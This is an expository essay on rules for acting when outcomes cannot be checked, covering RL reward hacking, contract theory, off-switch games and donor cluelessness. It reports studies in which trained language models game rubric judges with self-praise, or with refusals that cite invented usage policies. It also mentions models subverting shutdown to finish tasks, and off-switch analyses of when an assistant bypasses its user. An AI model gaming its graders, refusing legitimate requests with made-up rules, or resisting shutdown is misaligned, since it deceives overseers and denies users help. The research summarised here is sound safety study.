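Nobody can build an ideal Bayesian imitator, so the experiment tested for the same weakness in Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent was trained to play a teacher in a conversation and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent had a fixed KL budget for each conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half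 the maximum reward. With a budget of 10, the agent moved in the same direction, but the budget was too small for complete silence. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the budget-20 agent's in 89 percent of comparisons, and better than the budget-10 agent's in 85 percent.

Staying silent added little KL divergence because silence is a simple pattern. Most of the divergence came from the agent's first few turns, after which Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence. A KL divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. They acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of the theory, because the silent policy was simple for reasons unrelated to being optimal and the outcome was merely bad.

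A $\chi^2$ penalty would be much stricter here. Behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 has a KL divergence of 10 but a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 22,000. The penalty would probably have prevented the silence, but also any excellent teaching that was equally rare in the training data. Any limit based on rarity has this drawback, because it treats unusually good and unusually bad acts alike.

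Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put an act at 3 percent, 1 percent and zero, the imitator uses zero. As long as one of the models is correct, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. The probabilities can then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. The agent therefore depends on someone being available to answer, and nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

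### Training on tasks that nobody can check automatically

Developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its final answers, but they have no such check for medical advice or creative writing. For these tasks, they often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, and have another language model judge which criteria the answer meets. The reward is typically the weighted share of criteria met. Recent experiments show how models learn to exploit these judges.

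*AdvancedIF* (2025) reports one crude trick, in which a model trained with a rubric began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge wrongly gave them high marks. The researchers trained a better judge and added two criteria to check for such tricks. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but such a fix only works for tricks that someone has noticed.

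In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured less obvious exploitation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models from different companies marked the same answers for comparison. At each stage, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit but all three comparison models rejected.

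| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A check before training can be misleading, as the two percentages show even though they have different denominators. The weak judge was right about most criteria in ordinary answers, but once the model had trained against it, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The weak judge typically erred by crediting answers that met only half of a criterion or merely touched on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

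The panel's members are also language models, so they might share some of the judges' mistakes. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, somewhat reduce this concern. The model trained with the weak judge reached its highest score after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

A better judge could not correct a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even after training with a strong judge, model judges using the rubric rated the trained model's answers higher, but model judges asked only which answer was better chose the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This gap between the rubric and good medical advice would have remained even if the judge had applied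 every criterion perfectly.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to fool. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and used those judges to train other models. On a fixed set of answers, the trained judges that reasoned agreed with the gold standard only slightly more than those that did not, but the difference in training was large. As training went on, models trained with non-reasoning judges scored higher with their own judge but lower with the gold standard, while models trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with both.

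When the researchers read the answers, they found that the high-scoring models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. These answers got undeserved high scores from the gold standard, although its instructions already included a rule against answers written to win high scores, and from GPT-4.1, which judges a popular public test. On that test, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the baseline model in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above much more capable models. Liu and colleagues had not found that a KL penalty improved performance, so they used none by default. Their result therefore doesn't show what a strict penalty would have prevented.

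The gold standard in this experiment was itself a proxy, and its high scores concealed the failure until people looked at the answers. Other studies that use one model to check another should therefore be read with caution. For example, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family mark answers every 20 training steps, and counts a growing gap between the two judges' scores as a sign of hacking. Such a gap is useful evidence of a problem, but it won't appear if the model fools both judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by planting known biases in a judge. The researchers then know which biases the model can exploit and can test whether an automatic detector finds them.

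Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a stronger judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns, the gap between the likelihoods with and without the rubric shrinks. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's marks peaked, while the weak judge's marks kept rising almost to the end. A developer who stopped there would avoid most of the later damage, much as the engineer would if she stopped after testing 100 filters. But the panel's marks come from the same rubric, so this signal gives no warning if the rubric leaves out something important, such as whether the advice is true.

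## What rules work when one party cannot check another?

Employers who reward measurable results face much the same problem as developers who train a model against a judge. Economists study this problem as a relationship between a *principal*, who wants something done, and an *agent*, who does it for her. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal, and the two may want different things.

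In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between such parties, a fact is "unverifiable" if no court or other enforcer could establish it. A homeowner and her decorator may both know that he skimped on preparing the walls. If neither could prove it to a judge, a bonus for careful preparation would be worthless, because she could refuse to pay after good work and he could demand payment after bad work. No enforceable reward can depend on such a fact. The same is true if the principal herself cannot tell what happened.

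A principal needs a rule that someone else will follow, whereas Jill, when she chose a drug, needed only a rule she could apply herself. "Ask only for the money you need" is a clear instruction, but a department that gets more by exaggerating will probably ignore it. A rule is implementable here only if the agent, given what he knows and wants, does at least as well by following it as by breaking it.

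### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure, and preferred a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be best even when some results are easy to measure and the agent responds strongly to pay.

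In the main version of their model, the agent's costs depend only on the total attention he gives to all his tasks, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Take a teacher who will happily prepare lessons for 10 hours a week on a flat salary. He spends $t_1$ hours on test practice and $t_2$ hours on class discussions, and doesn't mind how he divides them. The school can measure what test practice achieves, but not what discussion achieves. The value to his students is

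$$4\sqrt{t_1} + 4\sqrt{t_2}$$

On a flat salary, the teacher has no reason to refuse when the head asks for five hours each of test practice and discussion, which gives a value of 17.9. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, he spends all his time on test practice, because an hour of discussion is just as tiring but earns him no bonus. Even if the bonus also persuades him to work 14 hours, the value falls to 15.0. He would have to work 20 hours for his students to be as well off as under the flat salary, and the school would be paying for the extra effort.

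The flat salary works in this example because the teacher is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If he would do nothing without one, even lopsided effort would be an improvement.

Besides changing how it pays, an employer can restrict activities that compete with the work, or divide up the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a salesperson on commission can have more freedom to run personal errands during office hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. If the school could separate the two kinds of teaching, it could pay a tutor by results for test practice and pay someone else a flat salary to lead discussions.

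Holmstrom and Milgrom describe their results as variations on the theory of the second best. If the school cannot reward discussion, it should reward test practice less strongly than if it could reward both. They also point to patterns that fit the theory. For example, electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when some aspects of sales performance are hard to measure. Such patterns suggest that firms respond to the problem, but they don't show that firms chose the best arrangement, and other theories might also explain them.

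### Limiting an agent's choices

Sometimes the principal cannot use pay but can decide which options the agent may choose from. For example, a company's local manager may know how much it should invest in his region. Headquarters would like to use his knowledge, but he always wants to invest somewhat too much because he enjoys running a large business.

In the standard model, the state $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, and headquarters wants the investment $a$ to equal $s$. The manager observes $s$ and wants $a$ to equal $s + b$, where $b$ is his bias. Headquarters loses $(a-s)^2$. Assume every state is equally likely and $b$ is 0.25. If the manager has full discretion, he always invests 0.25 too much, so the loss is $0.25^2$, or 0.0625. If headquarters ignores him and always invests 0.5, its average loss is one twelfth, or about 0.0833.

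A compromise is to let the manager choose any amount up to a cap $c$. He invests $s+b$ when that is below the cap, and $c$ otherwise. The average loss is then

$$L(c) = \int_0^{c-b} b^2\,ds + \int_{c-b}^{1} (c-s)^2\,ds = b^2(c-b) + \frac{b^3 + (1-c)^3}{3}$$

The derivative is $b^2 - (1-c)^2$, which is zero when $c = 1-b$. The best cap is therefore 0.75, and the average loss is about 0.0417, a third less than under full discretion. The manager invests 0.75 whenever the state is above 0.5. Those states also average 0.75, so when the cap binds, investment is right for headquarters on average. The best cap falls as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.5, the manager always wants at least 0.5 and the cap is also 0.5, so he has no discretion left.

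Economists have proved that a simple range of permitted actions is the best rule in this kind of model if the probabilities of the states meet a regularity condition, as the uniform distribution does. But a company entering an unfamiliar market may have no idea how likely each state is.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how headquarters can minimise its maximum regret in that case. The ideal loss is zero in every state, so regret equals loss. The paper shows that no fixed set of permitted actions has a maximum regret below $b^2$ or one quarter, whichever is smaller, because any fixed set that lets the manager use his information exposes headquarters to his full bias in some state. Among fixed sets, full discretion is therefore optimal when $b$ is at most 0.5, and no discretion is optimal when $b$ is larger.

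Headquarters can improve on this by choosing the permitted set at random. When the bias is 0.5, it could require an investment of 0.25 with probability one third, and otherwise let the manager choose anything from 0.5 to 1.

| State | Loss if the manager must invest 0.25 | Loss if he chooses from 0.5 to 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
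| 1 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |

The average loss is never above 0.1875, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for the best fixed set. The best random rule reduces the maximum further, to about 0.166. It always allows a default action

$$a_0 = b\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{\,1-1/b}\right)$$

which is about 0.41 here, and never allows anything between that and about 0.59. Above this gap, it sometimes lets the manager choose from a range whose limits vary at random. The gap protects the default. In the lowest state the manager would like to invest 0.5, so he would abandon 0.41 for anything closer to 0.5. An investment of 0.59 is just as far away on the other side, so he has no reason to switch.

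Headquarters could run this rule as an approval process. It randomly draws a minimum size for larger investments and announces it. The manager then either keeps the default or applies for more. With a fixed probability, his application succeeds and he chooses from the higher range. If it fails, he still gets the default, so he applies exactly when he prefers the higher range. He must know the minimum before he decides, or he would have to compare the default with an average of all the ranges he might get.

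For the original bias of 0.25, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Average loss if all states are equally likely | Largest average loss in any one state |
|---|---|---|
| Always invest 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |
| Full discretion | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Cap at 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 |
| Best random rule | 0.0568 | 0.0594 |

The random rule reduces the worst case by only 5 percent. If the states really are equally likely, its average loss is more than a third higher than the cap's. Headquarters would need to be very unsure of the probabilities, or face a much more biased manager, to prefer the random rule. An advantage of the rule is that headquarters doesn't need to know the exact bias. If it knows only the largest bias the manager could have, the rule for that bias is still optimal. He and colleagues argue that firms do something similar, citing companies that keep a project at its current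 size until it clears a hurdle and then commit much more money. Those hurdles resemble the gap, but they don't show that companies approve projects at random.

*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) studies a decision-maker who knows neither an expert's bias nor what evidence the expert could produce. In the paper's example, a chief executive wants to cut staff, and each division's manager designs the evaluations that will guide the cuts. Some managers want a large division and others a small one, and the chief executive does not know which. If she makes the best staffing decision given each evaluation, a manager may choose a less informative evaluation to get the number of staff he prefers. In the worst case, she loses everything she could have gained from perfect information.

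The best rule is a quota, such as dismissing 10 percent of the division regardless of the evaluations. The evaluations then determine who is dismissed but not how many, so the manager can't use them to change the size of his division. His remaining interest is the firm's success, so he has a reason to design the most useful evaluation he can. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a quota is optimal under maximin, minimax regret and a criterion based on the ratio to the best achievable result.

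The quota forces a division to dismiss people even when everyone in it is productive. The proof assumes that a manager is biased only about how many people to dismiss. If he wants to protect his friends, he still has every reason under a quota to design evaluations that favour them.

### Checking only the claims that matter

A principal may be able to establish the truth by hiring an auditor, for instance, but checking everyone might cost more than it is worth. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives the best rule for a principal who has one item to give away and cannot charge for it. She names a favoured agent and a threshold. If everyone else claims a value below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the item and she checks nobody. Otherwise, she checks whoever makes the highest claim and hands over the item only if the claim is true.

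For example, a foundation has one grant and two applicants, laboratories A and B. The value of funding each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and an audit costs 8. The foundation favours A. If it funds A without an audit, it gets 50 on average. If B's true value is $v$ and the foundation funds the better laboratory after an audit, it gets the average of the larger value minus 8. These are equal when

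$$\frac{100^2 + v^2}{200} - 8 = 50$$

which gives a threshold of 40. Neither laboratory can gain by exaggerating, because an exaggerated claim can win only if it survives an audit, and it won't.

| Rule | Average value after audit costs |
|---|---|
| Always fund A | 50.0 |
| Always audit the higher claim | 58.7 |
| Favour A, with a threshold of 40 | 60.8 |
| Ideal rule, with free information | 66.7 |

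The foundation sometimes funds the worse laboratory. For example, A still gets the grant if A is worth 5 and B is worth 35. Accepting these mistakes costs less than auditing every time. Since the two laboratories look identical beforehand, the foundation could also toss a coin to decide which to favour. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that every optimal rule is essentially a random choice among the best rules of this kind. Applicants can understand such a rule easily, and *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak et al., 2022) also calls these rules attractive for their simplicity and interpretability.

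If the foundation discovers the truth only after it has awarded the grant, it has to rely on penalties. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, found that when there are many candidates and penalties are limited, the principal (here, the foundation) should shortlist everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then pick a winner from the shortlist at random. Including some weak candidates gives them a reason to be honest. Suppose the penalty takes back 80 percent of what the prize is worth. A weak candidate who lies has the same chance of winning as a strong one but keeps only a fifth of the prize's value, so he will tell the truth if honesty gives him at least a fifth of that chance.

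*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) applies the same approach to a principal who must decide whether to adopt a new policy. Each person affected knows what the policy would be worth to the principal in his own area, but also wants a particular decision. Under the best rule, each person either votes for or against the policy or makes a specific claim. The principal gives a vote a standard weight and reduces a claim by the cost of checking it. She then adds up all the weights and adopts the policy if the total is positive. She checks a claim only if it is decisive, meaning that the decision would have been different if the person had merely voted.

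Suppose a chief executive gives each vote a weight of 5 and can check any claim at a cost of 2. Ana claims that a policy would gain her division 14, which counts as 12 after subtracting the cost of checking. Two colleagues vote against the policy, so the total is 2 and favours it. If Ana had only voted, the total would have been −5. Her claim therefore changes the outcome, so the chief executive checks it. If one of the colleagues had supported the policy, it would have passed with Ana's vote alone, and the chief executive would not have needed to check her claim.

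The standard weight treats weak supporters as if they cared more than they do. This distorts some decisions, but it makes weak supporters less tempted to exaggerate, so the principal can check fewer claims. Erlanson and Kleiner suggest that the European Commission could apply this idea to merger reviews by crediting every merger with a standard efficiency gain, even without documents, and investigating larger claims only if they would change its decision.

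### Deferring to someone whose wishes are uncertain

In all these cases, the agent knew what he wanted and the principal tried to limit the damage. An AI system built to help someone may instead share her goal without knowing exactly what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares this problem to an incomplete contract, because the designer cannot specify in advance a reward that leads to the right behaviour in every situation.

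Their game has a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that would be worth $U$ to the human, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it or switches the robot off. A human who knows $U$ and makes no mistakes allows the action only if it is good for her. Waiting is then worth at least as much as anything the robot could do alone:

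$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0)$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 8, because the human will stop the action if it is harmful. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

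The advantage of waiting depends on the human's judgement. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8 - 12e$, so the robot should wait only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. A more confident robot has less reason to wait. If it puts the chance of harm at only 1 percent, it should wait only if she is wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car should not offer him an off switch.

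They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the value of waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi'(U)$ is how fast that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her choices track what is good for her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes particular forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

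Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty about what people want matches the evidence. If it doubted everything, it could not tell which action to propose. They also acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn about her wishes in some other way, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

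The human may also lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant helping a user delete files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, but only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Her system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
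|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, because old code does little harm on the wrong system. The assistant should therefore sometimes bypass even a perfectly rational human. If either the human or the assistant could tell the other everything they knew, the better-informed one could make the decision and the average would rise to 2.

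Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often under the best joint policy. A designer therefore can't assume that better-informed users will get more control.

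All these calculations assume that the assistant shares the human's goal. If she can't verify this, she can't tell a helpful decision to bypass her from a harmful one. In the file example, requiring the assistant to always ask would leave her 0.75 worse off on average, but she might reasonably accept the rule as a safeguard.

### When people cannot rank their options

A robot has to learn what people want from their choices, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add this learning to the game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The human first reveals some of her preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate how much she values each option. She sometimes errs when two options are close in value. The paper proves that a robot that treats its estimate as certain should never defer to such a person. It also reports simulations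 of 1,000 sets of preferences, in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons each time. The robot never deferred when it used a single best estimate, but it sometimes did with each of three methods that represented its uncertainty.

Asking also takes people's time. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 4 more than acting at once, so the robot should not ask if the human would lose more than 4 by being interrupted. If asking causes any loss, a robot that is certain what the human wants never defers to her, even if she makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep control should not penalise a robot for asking.

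They argue that the usual way of collecting preferences creates a further problem. Developers often show people two answers from a language model and require them to pick one, even if they find the answers incomparable. Suppose a buyer is comparing two suppliers, where X is better by 3 on price and Y is better by 2 on reliability. If she must choose, she picks X when she gives price more than 40 percent of the weight. If her weighting wavers around that figure, she may pick X on Monday and Y on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a single fixed ranking will treat the switch as a mistake. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will stop deferring to her, even though she has done nothing irrational.

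Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that two options are incomparable. The robot then learns several measures of value instead of one, and treats one act as better than another only if it dominates the other on those measures. With a rational human, no other act dominates deferring. This is weaker than the original result, in which deferring was at least as good as every alternative. Acting at once might also be undominated, and the robot would then need another rule to choose between acting and deferring. Benavoli and colleagues make inaction the default when the robot cannot compare its options.

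For shutdown commands, Benavoli and colleagues propose a *lexicographic* ranking, in which a robot compares its options first by whether they obey the command and considers its tasks only to break ties. They cite tests in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If the robot were simply given a fixed amount of extra value for obeying, enough remaining work could outweigh it. For example, if obeying is worth 100 and each remaining task is worth 10, eleven tasks would outweigh obeying.

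Such a strict priority would be unworkable for a vaguer rule such as "do not kill", since a robot that followed it literally could never drive a car. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier because the command is clear and designers can prepare for its effects, just as a pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off. But a robot can obey every shutdown command and still act before anyone can give one. The file-deleting assistant could run old code without asking and break no command, so a user who wants it to ask first would need a separate rule.

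## What should an altruist do when total consequences cannot be known?

The file-deleting assistant could ask its user, who knew something it did not. A donor who wants her money to do the most good has nobody to ask, because nobody knows all the consequences a gift will have over the coming centuries. Philosophers call her *clueless* if she has no justified view on which of two acts has the better total consequences.

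*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) compares gifts to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a critically ill child a special experience, such as a day as Batman's sidekick. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes mosquito nets at about $4.50 each, and the evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the charity saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, usually think the nets are clearly the better choice.

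The philosopher James Lenman challenged this confidence in 2000. Anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to count all of them, and no one can foresee most of them. Mogensen illustrates the point with Johann Kühberger, who reportedly said that as a boy he had rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Less dramatic acts can matter just as much, because any decision that affected when Kühberger's parents conceived him also affected whether he was there to save Hitler. If ordinary acts have effects like these for as long as people exist, the child's life or the wish is only a tiny part of the total.

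### Effects that do not cancel out

One reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. The donor has no more reason to think that the nets will lead to the birth of a future tyrant than that the wish will, so she can give both possibilities the same probability and decide by the effects she can foresee. Hilary Greaves accepted this reply in 2016 for cases where the evidence is symmetrical, but pointed out that the evidence often isn't.

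The donor has specific reasons to expect the nets to change the size of the population, and these reasons conflict. More children will survive, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Some studies find that the fall in births fully offsets the deaths averted, while others find that it offsets only some of them. It is also unclear which result she should hope for. A larger population puts more strain on the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. She cannot tell which considerations weigh more and has no reason to think they balance exactly.

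Very small effects on extinction risk could determine whether a gift does more good than harm. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. If so, a gift that saved one child would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of extinction by more than one part in ten quadrillion, a change too small for any study to detect.

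Greaves and Mogensen therefore represent the donor's beliefs with imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The maximality rule permits an act unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set. Mogensen argues that the set should include at least one function on which the wish has the higher expected value, so the donor may choose either charity. He expects the same result for other charities that GiveWell recommends, and doubts that there is good evidence for projects meant to improve the distant future.

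Mogensen admits he cannot prove that the set must be this wide, and relies on the intuition that the evidence is very poor. A third charity could also beat the wish on every function in the set without beating the nets, so adding options might rule out the wish. Maximality can also let an agent turn down a sure gain. Suppose she is offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if it rains and costs her $10 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. But if she thinks the chance of rain could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, each bet's expected value ranges from −$7.50 to $12.50, so she may decline both. Mogensen still knows of no rule that is better overall.

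Greaves and William MacAskill have defended *longtermism*, roughly the view that what matters most about our acts is their effect on the far future. They doubt that any plausible amount of imprecision in our probabilities undermines it. For example, they think no reasonable probability function implies that work on reducing the risks of AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) calls this overconfident because attempts to protect the future can backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research on preventing pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. These examples show that such work could do harm, but not how likely the harm is, so they don't settle how wide the range of reasonable probabilities should be.

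### Rules that ignore the far future

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen suggested another response in 2020. They distinguish the rationality of an act from the rationality of the procedure that leads to it, much as Bales separated a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. Someone who tried to trace the effects of every purchase over the next thousand years would never get anything done. She can therefore rationally follow a heuristic that ignores the far future, such as giving to the charity with the best measured results, even if far-future effects determine which gift is better.

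Other simple rules that ignore information, such as dividing a portfolio equally among assets, have done well. Researchers could show this because they had decades of returns to test each rule against, but nobody has a record of the total consequences of past gifts.

DiGiovanni argues in *Cluelessness* (2026) that a heuristic gives a donor no impartial reason to prefer an act unless she has grounds to think the heuristic tracks total consequences. He would trust an intuitive comparison if people understood the relevant mechanisms well and had succeeded consistently in similar situations. A malaria charity meets both conditions when it predicts how many deaths its nets will prevent, but not when it predicts how the nets will affect civilisation. Past success can even mislead. Farmers might have done well for generations by adopting whatever raised their harvests, but they would have learned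 little from that success about the effect on the climate.

Gregory Lewis has replied that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so similar guesses about which acts are better should also be slightly better than chance, and that would be enough to guide a choice. DiGiovanni accepts that forecasting research is weak evidence that such guesses beat chance. But he argues that the donor must weigh this evidence against possible biases in which consequences occur to her, and against models that support different conclusions. He sees no non-arbitrary way to do this.

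His objection is strong against the claim that near-term heuristics produce the best total consequences. It is weaker against the claim that following them is rational, since a person may have no better procedure. But a donor who wants to do the most good would probably like more assurance than that.

### Setting aside what cannot be compared

Kollin and colleagues propose *bracketing*, in which the agent bases her choice only on the consequences she is not clueless about. They illustrate it with a simplified version of the donation case.

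| Gift | Child at risk of malaria | Child hoping for a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

With the wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3. Suppose that with the nets it could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. (The original example has a range of 0.3 to 0.8, which must be a slip, because the nets could then never be better for future people than the wish, and the example requires that comparison to be indeterminate.) The wish has a total expected value of 6, while the nets could have anything from −60 to 30, so maximality permits either gift.

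In *bottom-up bracketing*, the donor starts with individual beneficiaries:

1. She compares the gifts for each beneficiary separately. The nets are better for the first child and the wish is better for the second. For future people, the wish is worth 5 and the nets are worth between −70 and 20, so the comparison is indeterminate.
2. She sets aside every beneficiary for whom the comparison is indeterminate, in this case future people.
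3. She adds up the values for everyone else. The nets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1, so she buys the nets.

In *top-down bracketing*, she finds every group for which one gift is determinately better or the two are equally good, and keeps those she cannot enlarge without losing this property. Here the only such group is the two children together, so she again buys the nets. If there are several, she prefers an act only if it is at least as good for all of them and better for at least one.

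The two versions can give different answers. In another example from the paper, with names added, the probability of state 1 could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Ida | Ben (state 1 / state 2) | Cal (state 1 / state 2) | Total in either state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 0 / 20 | 20 / 0 | 20 |

The comparison is indeterminate for Ben and for Cal, so under the bottom-up version the altruist sets both aside and chooses plan A because it is better for Ida. But plan B produces 9 more in total in every state. Bottom-up bracketing therefore violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an agent should not choose an act that is worse in every state. Under the top-down version, the altruist chooses B because the comparison is determinate for all three people together. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version for this reason.

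Top-down bracketing has its own oddity, because the choice of plan can depend on how responsibility is divided. Suppose a fourth person, like Ida, gets 1 from plan A and nothing from plan B. One office looks after Ida and Ben, and another looks after Cal and the fourth person. If each office used top-down bracketing for its own two people, both would choose A. A single office looking after all four would choose B, which gives a total of 20 instead of 12. Kollin and colleagues accept this result, because Ben and Cal together provide a strong reason for B that neither provides alone.

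Both versions can also rank options in a cycle. Here the agent again has no idea which state is more likely.

| Plan | Ida | Ben in state 1 | Ben in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Q | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is indeterminate whether P or Q is better for Ben, so the altruist prefers P because it is better for Ida. The altruist prefers Q to R for the same reason. But in both states, Ben gains more from R over P than Ida loses, so the altruist prefers R to P.

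Someone could try to exploit this cycle. Suppose she has P and can swap it for a slightly worse version, P−. If she declines, she can swap P for Q, and if she declines again, for R. She reasons backwards. At the last step she would swap P for R, so at the second step she is choosing between Q and R, and she would take Q. At the first step, then, she is choosing between P− and Q. She prefers P− because it is better for Ida, so she ends up with something worse for everyone than the P she could have kept.

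Kollin and colleagues avoid this by adding a step before bracketing. The agent first discards any plan that requires her to choose something determinately worse, in total, than another result she could still reach. R is better in total than both P and P− in either state, so she discards the plans that end with P or P−. That leaves Q and R, and bracketing selects Q. Because she always discards such plans first, nobody can lead her to give up value for nothing.

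Under this procedure, she must turn down P−, although bracketing would favour it in a direct choice against Q. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they want bracketing to add to ordinary comparisons of total value, not override them. They are less sure of the procedure when the agent could gather information that would change which people she sets aside, because it might fail to recommend an inquiry that seems clearly worthwhile.

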